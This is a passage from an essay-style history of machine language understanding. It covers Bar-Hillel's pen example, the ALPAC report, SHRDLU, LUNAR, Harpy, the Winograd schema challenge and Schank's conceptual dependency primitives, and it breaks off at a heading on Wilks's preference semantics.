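Weaver would have disputed the claim about surrounding words. Even a program that knows nothing about sizes could use "toy" and "Little John" as evidence that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel granted that neighbouring words were powerful evidence, but he also gave the examples "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". These contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are nearby must give "pen" the same meaning in both, and will get one wrong. He thought Weaver's argument about N words held only for intelligent readers, who use their own knowledge to interpret the text.

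Bar-Hillel's claim that nobody could supply the knowledge is much weaker. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the choice, because a machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

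But this infinity is not an obstacle, because a program can store the number eight and compare it with any other number when it needs to. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might make such inferences, but he still objected that nobody had seriously proposed how to get it to make them when a person would. That objection was fair in 1960, but it didn't show that such a program was unimaginable.

A programmer could handle this sentence by entering typical sizes for boxes, inkstands and both kinds of pen, with a rule that a thing must be smaller than whatever it is in. The program would get the box and both inkstand sentences right. But it would reject the obvious reading of "The house was in the photograph", since houses are bigger than photographs. The programmer could add an exception for pictures, and another for stories, dreams and plans. Bar-Hillel had foreseen this. He allowed that an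 ad hoc procedure might handle his sentence, but said the next example would show its futility. So his argument was strong against writing the knowledge down by hand, although he claimed to have ruled out every other way of supplying it too.

He also warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settled all but four of the words, and those four had three renderings each, only 81 combinations would remain. But the last few words would need knowledge of the world, and he expected them to take many times the effort of all the rest. He wanted the field to build tools for human translators instead.

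### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was formed to advise the US agencies that funded the research. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked Minsky in 1961 whether he would live to see his prediction come true. Titus (1967) lists the members, who included David Hays of the RAND Corporation, later a co-author of the Prospero article, and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main lines of Bar-Hillel's critique and complained of "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain, so at least one member arrived with firm views.

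Much of the committee's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), is about economics. It has sections on how many translators the government employed, what it spent on them, and whether there was a shortage of translation or even an excess. An appendix that Hutchins (1996) considers as influential as the report itself describes an experiment in which the psychologist John Carroll had readers rate human and machine translations of the same Russian passages for intelligibility and fidelity to the original. The machine translations did worse on both. The committee concluded that existing programs translated too badly and cost too much to be worth using, and it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything better.

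Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had already been growing pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. The ALPAC report, often said to have ended the funding, seems to have completed a decline that was well under way. Some support continued, but according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985.

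One of the committee's arguments unfairly made the field look as if it had gone backwards. The committee compared a recent Georgetown translation with sentences from the 1954 system, noted that only the recent translation needed editing, and called the early results deceptively encouraging. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its designers had picked for it, while the later system had to translate texts that other people had written.

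Whether machine translation was useful also depended on the user. The American government could already hire people to translate Russian. Booth (1965), in *Mechanical Resolution of Linguistic Problems*, pointed out that a scientist deciding whether a foreign paper was worth reading could get by with a crude list of its technical terms in English. Andrew Booth had discussed machine translation with Weaver in the 1940s and had once been an enthusiast, but he later said he frankly didn't believe in it and called people who promised literary translation "bogus characters". From 1977, a Canadian system translated public weather forecasts from English into French every day. Forecasts use few words and few kinds of sentence, so the program seldom had to resolve an ambiguity like the one in Bar-Hillel's pen example.

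### Knowledge nobody typed in

In 1973 Michie concluded from these failures that machine translation "can only be solved by knowledge-based systems", by which he meant programs with an internal model of what a text is about. His evidence was a pair of sentences from Winograd. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one version because "they feared violence" and in the other because "they advocated revolution". A French translator has to write *ils* if "they" are the councilmen and *elles* if they are the women. The grammar is the same in both versions, and Michie thought the choice drew on knowledge of almost every area of social and political life.

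He was probably right that the choice takes knowledge. But that doesn't mean a programmer has to enter the knowledge as explicit facts, which is how the systems he had in mind worked.

In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and colleagues at IBM returned to Weaver's idea of decoding. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program searched for the English sentence *e* that gave the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first term is the probability of *e* as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that someone translating *e* into French would produce *f*. For example, "take" is the usual equivalent of *prendre*, so the second term favours translating *prendre une décision* as "take a decision". But if "make a decision" is much more common in English text, the first term can lead the program to choose that instead. The group estimated the probabilities mainly from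 the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. These records supplied thousands of English originals to check against, which Weaver's codebreaker had lacked.

Nobody gave the program a grammar of French or any facts about parliaments. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006, and millions of people found it useful for getting the gist of a page. By then it was clear that much translation needed no model of the subject. But these systems worked from short stretches of text, and the few words around "pen" may not show whether it means a writing tool or an enclosure.

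From 2016 Google replaced its statistical system with neural networks. These represent words as lists of numbers, and training adjusts their settings until their output resembles human translations. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network in which the representation of each word can depend on every other word in the passage, and tested it first on translation. This design is close to Weaver's proposal with a very large N. Today's language models also use it, and they translate well even though translations are a small part of their training data.

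Michie's claim about method was therefore wrong as he meant it. The weaker point that hard cases require knowledge of the world still holds, because language models evidently learn a good deal of it from text. A current model will answer no when asked whether a toy box fits inside a fountain pen, and will give the sizes as the reason.

Given the whole story of Little John, such a model will normally choose the word for a playpen. This is poor evidence of understanding, because textbooks have printed the sentence with its explanation for decades and the model may have learned the answer from them. New sentence pairs modeled on Winograd's councilmen example are a better test. Researchers have written hundreds, and by about 2020 the best language models got roughly nine in ten of the original collection right, although some could be answered from word associations.

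Ordinary news text has also become too easy to reveal differences between the best translation systems, so the organisers of the field's main annual competition looked for harder material in 2025. Bar-Hillel's prediction that fully automatic translation of high quality would not come "in the foreseeable future" held for more than fifty years.

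## Understanding language in a restricted world

Bar-Hillel thought that nobody could give a machine all the knowledge readers bring to a text. One way round the problem was to restrict the machine to a microworld, a small artificial domain whose objects, properties and actions a programmer could specify completely in advance. Minsky and Papert (1970) devoted a section of *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* to microworlds. They conceded that such a model describes a fairyland, and that most statements about it would be false of the real world, but they still planned to build a collection of these models.

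The best-known microworld is that of Winograd's program SHRDLU. In his 1971 dissertation, Winograd pretended to be talking to a robot with one hand and an eye, although the robot existed only on a display screen. Its world contained a table, a box, and some coloured blocks and pyramids. Objects never rotated, and each rested on the one thing directly below its centre, so the program could not represent a bridge standing on two pillars. SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took between 5 and 20 seconds to process a sentence.

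Winograd's approach to meaning became known as procedural semantics, the view that the meaning of a sentence is a procedure to carry out. A question becomes a search, a command becomes a goal, and a statement becomes an instruction to store a fact or rule. The phrase "a red block" becomes an instruction to find an X such that X is a block and the colour of X is red. Winograd also wrote the definitions of individual words as small programs. The program for "one", as in "the green one", searched the earlier conversation for the noun that "one" replaced.

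### "Pick up a big red block"

The sample conversation in the dissertation opens with this command. When the user types it, a green block is standing on the red one. The program then does four kinds of work:

1. **Parsing.** The first word is a verb, so the grammar treats the sentence as a command. The dictionary marks "pick" as a verb that can combine with a word like "up", and the entry for "pick up" calls for an object. The part of the grammar that handles noun phrases then takes "a", "big", "red" and "block", and checks that "a" and "block" are both singular.
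2. **Reference.** The program turns the phrase into a description and searches its stored facts about the scene for an object that fits. Because the phrase begins with "a", any such object will do. The next command is "Grasp the pyramid", and since the scene contains three pyramids, the program replies that it doesn't understand which one the user means.
3. **Deduction.** To pick up the red block, the hand must grasp it, and to grasp it the hand must be empty and the top of the block clear. The green block is in the way, so the program sets itself the goal of getting rid of it. It looks for an empty space on the table and calls the same grasping procedure again, this time for the green block. If a choice causes trouble later, the program goes back and tries another.
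4. **Action.** The finished plan contains only three basic operations: move the hand, grasp and let go. The program works out the whole plan before it moves anything, then carries it out on the screen and types "OK".

These kinds of work overlapped, which was the most original part of the design. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or moving the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box. The program checked the scene while it was still parsing, found no blue pyramid on a block, and chose the second reading.

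SHRDLU also kept a record of its larger goals and the reason for each. When asked why it had moved a pyramid, it answered that this was to get rid of the pyramid. As the user kept asking why, SHRDLU gave a larger goal each time, from clearing a cube to building a stack, and finally answered "Because you asked me to". James Lighthill's 1973 report criticized most of AI, but he treated SHRDLU as a hopeful sign.

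### Enlarging the world

Winograd wrote that his language programs did not depend on any special subject, and that people had already adapted them to other uses. He expected that AI would "some day" combine language with vision, problem solving and other abilities, but gave no date. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* likewise held that thorough analysis of very specific phenomena was the way to reach a comprehensive theory. SHRDLU counts as a beginning only if researchers can enlarge restricted worlds, or join them, until they cover ordinary life.

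Enlarging a restricted world can break rules that worked before. Winograd's dissertation contrasts a red block that supports a pyramid with a "red bloc" that supports Egypt. A program can choose the right sense of "support" by labelling blocks as physical objects and blocs as political ones. If the programmer then adds families, "The father supports his son" may mean that he is holding the boy up or paying his rent. Fathers and sons are physical objects, so the label no longer distinguishes the two senses. Joining worlds together also adds work. If each pair of domains needs its own set of connections, ten domains need 45 sets and a hundred need 4,950.

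Minsky and Papert tried to list the knowledge needed to understand a story fragment in which Janet offers another child her lollipop in exchange for a ball. Their list included time, ownership, bargaining, eating, and how to compare the value of food with that of toys. They admitted that the list seemed endless at first, but conjectured that each piece would be compact once someone found the right basic concepts.

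The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this was the wrong way to divide things up. *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (Dreyfus, 1981) argues that the worlds of business and the theatre are local elaborations of a shared way of living, rather than separate parts that add up to everyday life, and that nobody can understand one without already understanding much of the rest. A later talk, *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998), describes microworlds as areas where the solution does not depend on common sense. If so, adding more of them will not produce common sense, because the designers chose each one so that it would not be needed.

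In one exchange, a user tells SHRDLU that he likes blocks that are not red but doesn't like anything that supports a pyramid, and the program stores this as two rules. When he asks whether he likes the box, the program answers no, because the box contains a pyramid and therefore supports it. The logic is sound, but the program uses "like" only as a label, with no connection to pleasure, habit or choice.

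When Winograd published the conversation again in 1972, the verb was "own". Herbert Simon said that SHRDLU could determine what someone owned without understanding what owning is. He suggested adding tests, such as whether the owner had a receipt or remembered acquiring the thing. Dreyfus answered that these tests would not be enough unless the program also understood that it could not own anything, because it did not belong to a community in which owning makes sense.

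I find no reason to demand that last piece of self-knowledge from a program that merely has to read about property.

Simon's tests still raise a difficulty for machine reading. Receipts make sense only to someone who knows about shops, money, loans, gifts and theft, so a programmer who adds receipts must also add knowledge of much of ordinary life.

Dreyfus was right about the programs of the time. Nobody joined SHRDLU to other microworlds to make a general reader, and Winograd soon stopped work on it and began a new system on different principles. But his objection applies to building the everyday world out of separate pieces, and there may be other ways to cover that world. Language models now converse about nearly any part of ordinary life, and they learned from text that nobody had divided into domains.

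Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, attacked the theory of meaning in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991) describes the paper's target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor argued that translating English into a program's instructions only replaces one set of symbols with another, and leaves open how either set relates to the world. SHRDLU's procedure for "block", for instance, only searches a table of entries.

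A defender could connect the program to a real camera and arm, so that "block" called a procedure for recognising blocks. Fodor thought this revived an old mistake, equating a word's meaning with the way people check whether it applies. People recognise a chair differently by sight and by touch, but "chair" means the same thing in both cases. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird replied in the same journal, defending procedures as an account of how people grasp and use meanings. Fodor's objection seriously weakens procedural semantics as a theory of what words refer to. It has much less bearing on whether a program will answer questions correctly, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have used it to predict what machines would be able to do.

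Winograd's own later criticism was more practical. In 1976 he wrote that AI programs of the late 1960s and early 1970s were "much too literal". They used words as bricks to build meanings, whereas people treat words as hints, so the programs coped badly with fragments, metaphor and subjects that are hard to formalise. He developed these doubts in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he recalled working through SHRDLU's famous conversation line by line. He said the program would probably handle a question similar to one in the conversation, but he had never tried to make it usable by other people. The published conversation was therefore a demonstration and could not show how often the program would fail with other users.

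### LUNAR and the geologists

William Woods and his colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) did let strangers use their program. LUNAR, the Moon-rock system that Michie had mentioned, answered typed questions about chemical analyses of samples from the Apollo missions. Woods's *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* places LUNAR in a series of systems, the first of which dealt with airline timetables.

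LUNAR also treated meaning as a procedure. For example, it parsed a question about the average concentration of aluminium in alkali-rich rocks and translated it into a formal query for finding those rocks, collecting their aluminium figures and calculating the mean. Its vocabulary of about 3,500 words was many times the size of SHRDLU's.

At a lunar science conference in Houston in January 1971, geologists put 111 requests to LUNAR. It handled 78% of them correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and the remaining 10% failed because of gaps in its handling of English. The 90% success rate that people often quote therefore includes the 12% that LUNAR would have handled correctly if the clerical errors had been fixed.

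Either figure is impressive for 1971 and is better evidence than a conversation the programmer has rehearsed. But the geologists knew what the database contained and had little reason to ask about anything else. Their jargon also helped, since a word like "concentration" has one likely meaning in a table of chemical analyses and several in a novel. *Computerworld* announced the system in April 1973 with a headline saying that one "Lunar" step "may be a leap" (reproduced in the McGovern Foundation's *Geologists use natural language system to study moon samples*). Yet when BBN later built a system for questions about business trips, its programmers could reuse methods of parsing and interpretation, but not the facts about aluminium, which were irrelevant to air fares.

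### Speech understanding by numbers

In 1969 John Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC, wrote a sceptical letter to an acoustics journal about speech recognition. He argued that a machine could not type whatever people said unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, chose to fund systems with a smaller goal, understanding speech about one restricted task.

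In 1971, a study group under Allen Newell set targets for speech understanding. Within five years, a system should accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone. It should have a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The group allowed a "highly artificial syntax". The system should respond within a few times the length of the utterance, running on a computer far faster than those then in use.

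Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met these targets in 1976. It handled requests to retrieve documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood 5% of the test sentences, spoken by both men and women. A sentence counted as understood if the system identified the right request, even if it got a minor word wrong.

Much of Harpy's success came from its restricted grammar, which allowed an average of only about 33 words at each point in a sentence. A vocabulary of 1,011 words allows about a billion billion six-word sentences (1,011⁶) without a grammar, but only about 1.3 billion (33⁶) with 33 choices at each point. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes how the program stored the permitted sentences and their pronunciations as a single network and followed only the few most promising paths through it.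 An earlier Carnegie Mellon system had represented knowledge as procedures, much as SHRDLU did, but Lowerre replaced them with the network.

Dennis Klatt of MIT compared the final systems in a 1977 review:

| System | Vocabulary | Average choices at each word | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 33 | 91% |
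| Hearsay-II, with a looser grammar | 1,011 | 46 | 74% |
| HWIM, BBN | 1,097 | 196 | 44% |
| System Development Corporation | 1,000 | 105 | 24% |

These scores don't rank the laboratories fairly, because BBN's system faced about six times as many choices at each word as Harpy did. The two Hearsay-II results come from a small test, but they suggest how quickly accuracy could fall when the grammar became looser.

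ARPA nevertheless declined to pay for the five-year programme that researchers had hoped would follow. One reason was the targets, which specified the size of the vocabulary but not how many words could come next at each point in a sentence, so a laboratory could meet them with a grammar that allowed few. Anyone using Harpy would have had to learn which sentences its network contained. Harpy was also slow. Each second of speech took about 28 million instructions, and Carnegie Mellon's computer carried out roughly 0.4 million a second, so a three-second question needed three and a half minutes. That was within the target, which assumed a much faster machine, but it was too slow for practical use in 1976. George Heilmeier, who had become the agency's director in 1975, was also pressing AI researchers to show military uses for their work. It is hard to say which reason mattered most.

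KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, credits the programme manager Charles Wayne with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s and tying it to shared evaluation. When every laboratory takes the same test, none can improve its score by choosing its own grammar.

### The councilmen and the trophy

LUNAR and Harpy could ignore whatever lay outside their tasks. A program could not do that with Winograd's councilmen sentences, in which "they" either feared violence or advocated revolution. Labels like those that distinguish blocks from blocs do not show whether "they" are the councilmen or the women, since both groups are human and can fear or advocate things. Winograd thought a program would need to work out that councilmen usually favour law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries.

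Suppose a programmer adds that fact to SHRDLU, along with a rule that officials refuse permits for events they expect to turn violent. The program could then handle both sentences, but the new rule would give the wrong answer for a passive version that Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) discuss in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence." Readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators, even though the facts about councils and violence are the same, because the form of a sentence can outweigh what readers know about the world.

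In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas, as a test of understanding. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", which has a twin ending in "small". The sentences in each pair differ by only a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. A crude rule, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets exactly one right. Levesque also excluded pairs that simple word associations could settle, such as one about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

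Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. In the only public contest, held in 2016, the best of six systems correctly answered 58% of a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

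Progress was then very fast. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first result above chance on the full collection to 2018, with a score of 57.1%. Kocijan and colleagues report that one language model reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people. Both models had received extra training on similar problems.

Davis and several others who had promoted the challenge concluded that beating it did not show that a program had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without making progress on understanding. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations could settle 37 of the first 273 sentences. A program that got those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, almost exactly the 2018 result. But such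 simple associations cannot explain a score of 90%.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered further explanations: lenient scoring, subtler clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. Scoring each sentence separately is lenient because a program can get 90% of the sentences right while still getting one wrong in every fifth pair. When Elazar's group corrected for these problems, the models' performance dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues point out, however, that this analysis covered models trained specifically for the task, not the later ones that succeeded without such training.

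Winograd and Levesque had both assumed that a machine would have to resolve these pronouns as people seem to, by reasoning from common-sense knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues call this a mistake, since the models succeeded with little evidence that they could reason that way consistently. But the models may have picked up much of the relevant knowledge from text and stored it in a form nobody had written down, which would explain the scores equally well.

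One way to choose between these explanations is to check whether a model applies the same knowledge to other tasks. The fact that large things don't fit into small containers should help it follow a story about packing or plan how to load a van, as well as interpret "it". Kocijan and colleagues suggested broader tests of this kind, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now routinely do both, though with some errors, which is much stronger evidence of usable common-sense knowledge than any score on the schemas.

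## Meaning built from a small set of primitives

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's definitions for a world of blocks. Roger Schank, a linguist at Stanford's AI laboratory and later at Yale, wanted a notation for the meaning of any sentence on any subject. He called his theory conceptual dependency. Furcy (1999) gives the main claim of Schank's 1972 paper as "the basis of natural language is conceptual". On this view, people store a sentence's meaning in a form that contains no words of any language, and a program should do the same.

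In *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* (1975), Schank argued that memory must use a canonical form, in which any two sentences with the same meaning have the same representation. People can say the same thing in many ways, and he thought it unreasonable to suppose that they constantly check whether a fact stored in one wording matches a fact stored in another. He ruled out words as the elements of this form because one word may have several meanings and several words may share one. He also cited experiments in which people remembered the gist of a sentence but confused its wording with other wordings. Those experiments suggest that people store meanings, but they provide very little evidence about what form those meanings take.

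### The primitive acts

Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, recalled that the first version of his meaning representation, published in 1969, looked a lot like English words with arrows between them. By 1970 this had become hard to manage. His group numbered the different senses of a verb, and seemed to need a different "have" for having a soda, having ten dollars and having cancer.

The first primitive came from the sentence "I want money." The speaker wants someone to do something that moves money from that person to the speaker. Schank's notation had slots for the actor, object, donor and recipient of an action, and he could fill all four, but he had no name for the action itself. He called it "trans", for transfer, and found that it also covered what "give", "take", "buy" and "sell" have in common.

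Most accounts of the theory list eleven primitive acts:

| Act | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ATRANS | Transfer of possession, ownership or control | give |
| PTRANS | Transfer of an object from one place to another | go |
| PROPEL | Applying physical force to an object | push |
| MOVE | Moving a part of one's own body | raise an arm |
| GRASP | Taking hold of an object | clutch |
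| INGEST | Taking something into the body | eat, breathe |
| EXPEL | Pushing something out of the body | spit |
| MTRANS | Transfer of information between animals or within one | tell, remember |
| MBUILD | Making new information out of old | imagine |
| SPEAK | Making a noise with the mouth | shout |
| ATTEND | Directing a sense organ at something | listen |

The list of primitive acts kept changing. *Inference and the Computer Understanding of Natural Language* (Schank and Rieger, 1973) listed fourteen, with separate acts for smelling, looking and listening and another for thinking about an idea. By 1975 Schank had replaced the three sense acts with ATTEND and had just added PLAN, for working out the steps to a goal. He added a new act only if it allowed inferences that no existing act did.

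Many verbs don't name an action. "John hurt Mary" leaves open what John did, so Schank and Rieger wrote it as an unspecified DO that caused Mary's health to fall from X to X − 2.

### Giving and selling

In this notation, "John gave Mary a book" is a single transfer:

- ATRANS: actor John; object book; from John to Mary

"John sold Mary a book" has two, each of which causes the other:

- ATRANS: actor John; object book; from John to Mary
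- ATRANS: actor Mary; object money; from Mary to John

"John sold Mary a book" doesn't mention money, but the dictionary entry for "sell" supplies it unless the text names some other payment. "Mary bought a book from John" produces the same two transfers, the book to Mary and the payment to John, so a program that has read it can answer "Did John sell Mary a book?" without a rule relating buying to selling.

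The same rules apply to both sentences because both contain the same first transfer. One rule implies that Mary now has the book. Another implies that she may be going to read it, because people normally use books to get information and having a book makes this possible. A third implies that John meant her to have it and expected the result to please him. For the sale, the first rule also applies to the money and implies that John now has it.

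A programmer writes each rule once and stores it under ATRANS, so three rules that apply to five verbs of transfer take three entries instead of fifteen. Schank made the same argument about MTRANS, where one rule that someone who receives information probably knows it can replace separate rules for seeing, hearing and reading.

Using so few primitives obscures some differences in meaning. ATRANS covers transfers of possession, ownership and control, but if John lends Mary a book, she has it without owning it. A rule that lets people sell what they have received would work for a gift but not for a loan, so the program also needs to record which relationship was transferred.

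### One notation for every language

Schank was originally interested in machine translation. He reasoned that people translate easily between two languages and in a sense think in neither, so the mind must represent meaning in a form that belongs to no language. This was the common structure Weaver had hoped for in 1949.

A common notation for meaning would have saved a great deal of work in translation. Translating directly between every pair of ten languages, in both directions, takes 90 programs. With a common notation it takes only 20, ten to turn sentences into meanings and ten to turn meanings into sentences. The benefit for machine reading would have been larger still, because the inference rules refer to acts rather than words. A rule about ATRANS written for English stories would also work for Japanese ones.

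But primitives help only after a program has worked out the right meaning of the words. An unambiguous notation has separate symbols for a writing pen and a playpen, and choosing between them is the problem Bar-Hillel had described.

Schank had high expectations but didn't say in print when he thought they would be met. In 1972 he hoped to build "a program that can learn, as a child does", so that nobody would have to spoon-feed it the enormous amount of information it needed. In 1973 he and Rieger described a system they thought worth having, which would suggest chicken soup when told that someone was going to buy aspirin for a cold. By 1975 Schank thought that his acts, together with a larger set of states and roles, could express "a large amount, if not all" of what people can say in natural language. He added that "it should be possible to handle most worlds with a very small set."

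The 1972 statement about learning was a hope and the 1975 statements were claims about method, so none of them missed a deadline as Simon's forecasts did. The hope still matters in judging the theory, because in the 1970s Schank's students wrote his programs' knowledge by hand. Language models have since learned from text, although they need far more of it than any child hears.

### MARGIE

*MARGIE* (Schank, Goldman and colleagues, 1973) presented a program that applied the theory. It accepted English sentences and produced either inferences or paraphrases. Three members of the group each wrote one part.

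Christopher Riesbeck wrote the parser, which translated sentences into conceptual dependency. Its dictionary attached tests to words. When the parser reached "take", for example, it checked the object. If the object was a medicine, the act was INGEST. If the object was itself an action, as in "take a beating", the parser built a causal structure. Otherwise "take" normally meant ATRANS. Grammar alone was not enough to interpret many sentences. "I hit Fred on the nose" and "I hit Fred in the park" have the same form, so the program also needed the information that a nose is part of Fred and a park is a place where he can be.

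Charles Rieger's MEMORY component drew the inferences. Neil Goldman's generator then turned the results back into English, using a series of tests to choose verbs. For example, it expressed INGEST as "drink" if the object was liquid and "eat" if it was solid.

MARGIE did best at paraphrase. Given that John killed Mary by choking her, it could produce the paraphrase that John strangled her, or that she died because she was unable to breathe. It could produce the second because its representation recorded the cause of death.

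### What followed from "John hit Mary"

Schank and Rieger's program MEMORY automatically drew conclusions from every sentence it received, "to see what they can see", whereas a program that proves theorems makes deductions only when it has something to prove. Because any conclusion might be false, MEMORY stored a measure of each one's credibility and a list of the facts behind it, so that it could revise its conclusions later.

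Schank and Rieger worked through the sentence "John hit Mary". Their rules add the following:

1. John hit her with his hand.
2. He moved his hand to do it.
3. Mary was hurt.
4. Mary had probably done something that hurt John and made him angry.
5. John knew that hurting Mary would please him.
6. John and Mary exist, John has hands, and the two were in the same place at the same time.

The fourth conclusion comes from a stored pattern called VENGEANCE, and it let the program reply "What did Mary do to make John angry?", a sensible question that goes well beyond the text.

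Every conclusion can set off further rules, so the number of conclusions can grow quickly. If Mary is hurt, she may want a doctor or revenge. If she and John were in the same place, each must have got there somehow. Suppose a sentence leads to only five conclusions, and each of those to five more. After four rounds, one sentence would have produced 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 conclusions, or 780 in total. Ten sentences would produce 7,800 before the program began comparing them with one another.

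MEMORY drew inferences in rounds and stopped at a depth its programmers could adjust. This limited the number of inferences, but it cut off important conclusions as well as trivial ones. An example from Schank's own work shows why depth is a poor guide to importance. A person who is offered a piece of chocolate answers, "I just had an ice cream cone." To see that this means no, a program must infer that being given the chocolate would let the person eat it, that eating it would satisfy them, and that the ice cream has already done so.

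The credibility measure did not help either, since it recorded only how likely a conclusion was, not whether it mattered. The conclusion that John has hands is almost certain but unimportant to a reader. The guess that Mary made him angry is more worth following up, even though it is much less certain.

Rieger (1974), in *Conceptual Memory*, had sixteen classes of inference by then and expected to find the relevant inferences at "points of contact", where conclusions drawn from different parts of a text confirmed or contradicted each other. He made the number and quality of these contacts his main definition of understanding. One of his examples was "Mary kissed John because he hit Bill." A program can reason forward from the blow to conclude that Bill was hurt, and back from the kiss to conclude that John had done something Mary liked. The two conclusions connect if Mary wanted Bill hurt.

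This is a good account of what makes a text coherent, and it explains why Rieger wanted so many inferences. But the program has to draw the irrelevant conclusions before it can find that they connect with nothing. Many of the connections it does find are also worthless, such as the one made because both halves of the sentence confirm that John exists. One section of Rieger's thesis is titled "Inference Cutoff: Is It a Real Issue?"

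By 1980 Schank described his group's causal chains as "both very precise and very cumbersome". He thought it was impossible to infer step by step how a person who enters a restaurant comes to pay a bill. His remedy was the script, which stores the whole sequence in advance.

### "Promise", "kiss" and "insult"

Conceptual dependency handles eating, pushing and carrying fairly well. It has much more trouble with actions whose importance is social.

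The obvious way to encode "John kissed Mary" is as a MOVE of John's lips to Mary. The same structure describes a parent kissing a child goodnight, two presidents kissing in greeting, and Judas kissing Jesus to identify him to the soldiers. Adding that the kiss pleased the person kissed would fit the child but not Jesus. Rieger's sentence about Mary and John makes sense only to a reader who knows that people kiss those they are pleased with, which the reader can't infer from the movement of lips.

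MTRANS can represent John telling Mary that he will come, but it doesn't distinguish a promise from a prediction or a threat. A promise obliges John to come, so Mary can complain if he stays away, and none of the eleven acts creates obligations. A programmer could store the obligation as a separate state, but would then have to write rules for how obligations arise, who can cancel them and what excuses count.

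"Insult" is harder still because it involves no particular action. John can insult Mary with a remark, a gesture or a failure to shake hands. The notation allows an unspecified DO that makes Mary unhappy, but this would also fit boring her or bringing her bad news. Something insults her mostly by implying that she deserves little respect, and the same words may be a joke between friends.

Schank's group came to accept part of this criticism. By 1980 Schank and Jaime Carbonell had introduced a set of "basic social acts" for actions with social consequences. These could distinguish promising from predicting. But the original list, which Schank had thought might cover nearly everything people can say, now needed a second one to supplement it.

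### The dispute over the primitives

Critics complained that breaking words into so few primitives loses distinctions. Schank and Rieger replied that a verb maps to a whole structure rather than a single act, and that the structure must lose no information. For instance, flying and walking are both PTRANS, but flying has PROPEL as its instrument and walking has MOVE.

Schank did not always keep to that standard. In 1975 he discussed "The bees endangered Bill", from which a program should guess that the bees might sting him. He remarked that "sting" and "bite" are synonyms to the average user, although someone treating Bill would want to know which had happened. A programmer can restore such differences by adding detail, but each addition lengthens the structures and brings them closer to a separate definition for every verb. Schank agreed that the primitive acts gave no simple meaning for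 "drive" and "dance". He encoded driving as PTRANS by means of PROPEL, and left the rest of what people know about it to a script.

Others thought the choice of acts was arbitrary. Schank answered that he had never set out to find a small set and had happened to find one that worked. He expected a different set of about the same size to replace it in time. In 1980 he added that his group had cared less about whether the set was ultimately correct than about whether it was usable, because students writing separate programs needed an agreed notation. That is a good defence of an engineering standard, but it gives much less support to the claim that people everywhere think in this form, which was Schank's reason for expecting the notation to work in every language.

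The most damaging objection was that a notation does not supply knowledge. The label INGEST contains no information about food, and Drew McDermott soon criticised AI researchers for giving programs names that suggested more than the programs contained. Schank largely agreed about the labels, writing in 1980 that "no primitive ACT meant anything in the system at all" apart from the inferences attached to it. The acts organised knowledge so that a program could find the right rules quickly.

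But somebody still had to write the rules. Schank and Rieger gave the example of John hitting Mary with a rock, from which the program should conclude that she was hurt. That conclusion is wrong if he hits her with a feather, so the rule for PROPEL must account for mass, acceleration and fragility. Schank also said that a real understanding system should handle a question about someone "moving down the street on those fancy wheels". Conceptual dependency represents the moving as PTRANS, but a program will identify the wheels as a car only if it has been given, or can infer, the fact that "wheels" can mean a car.

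### Wilks's preference semantics

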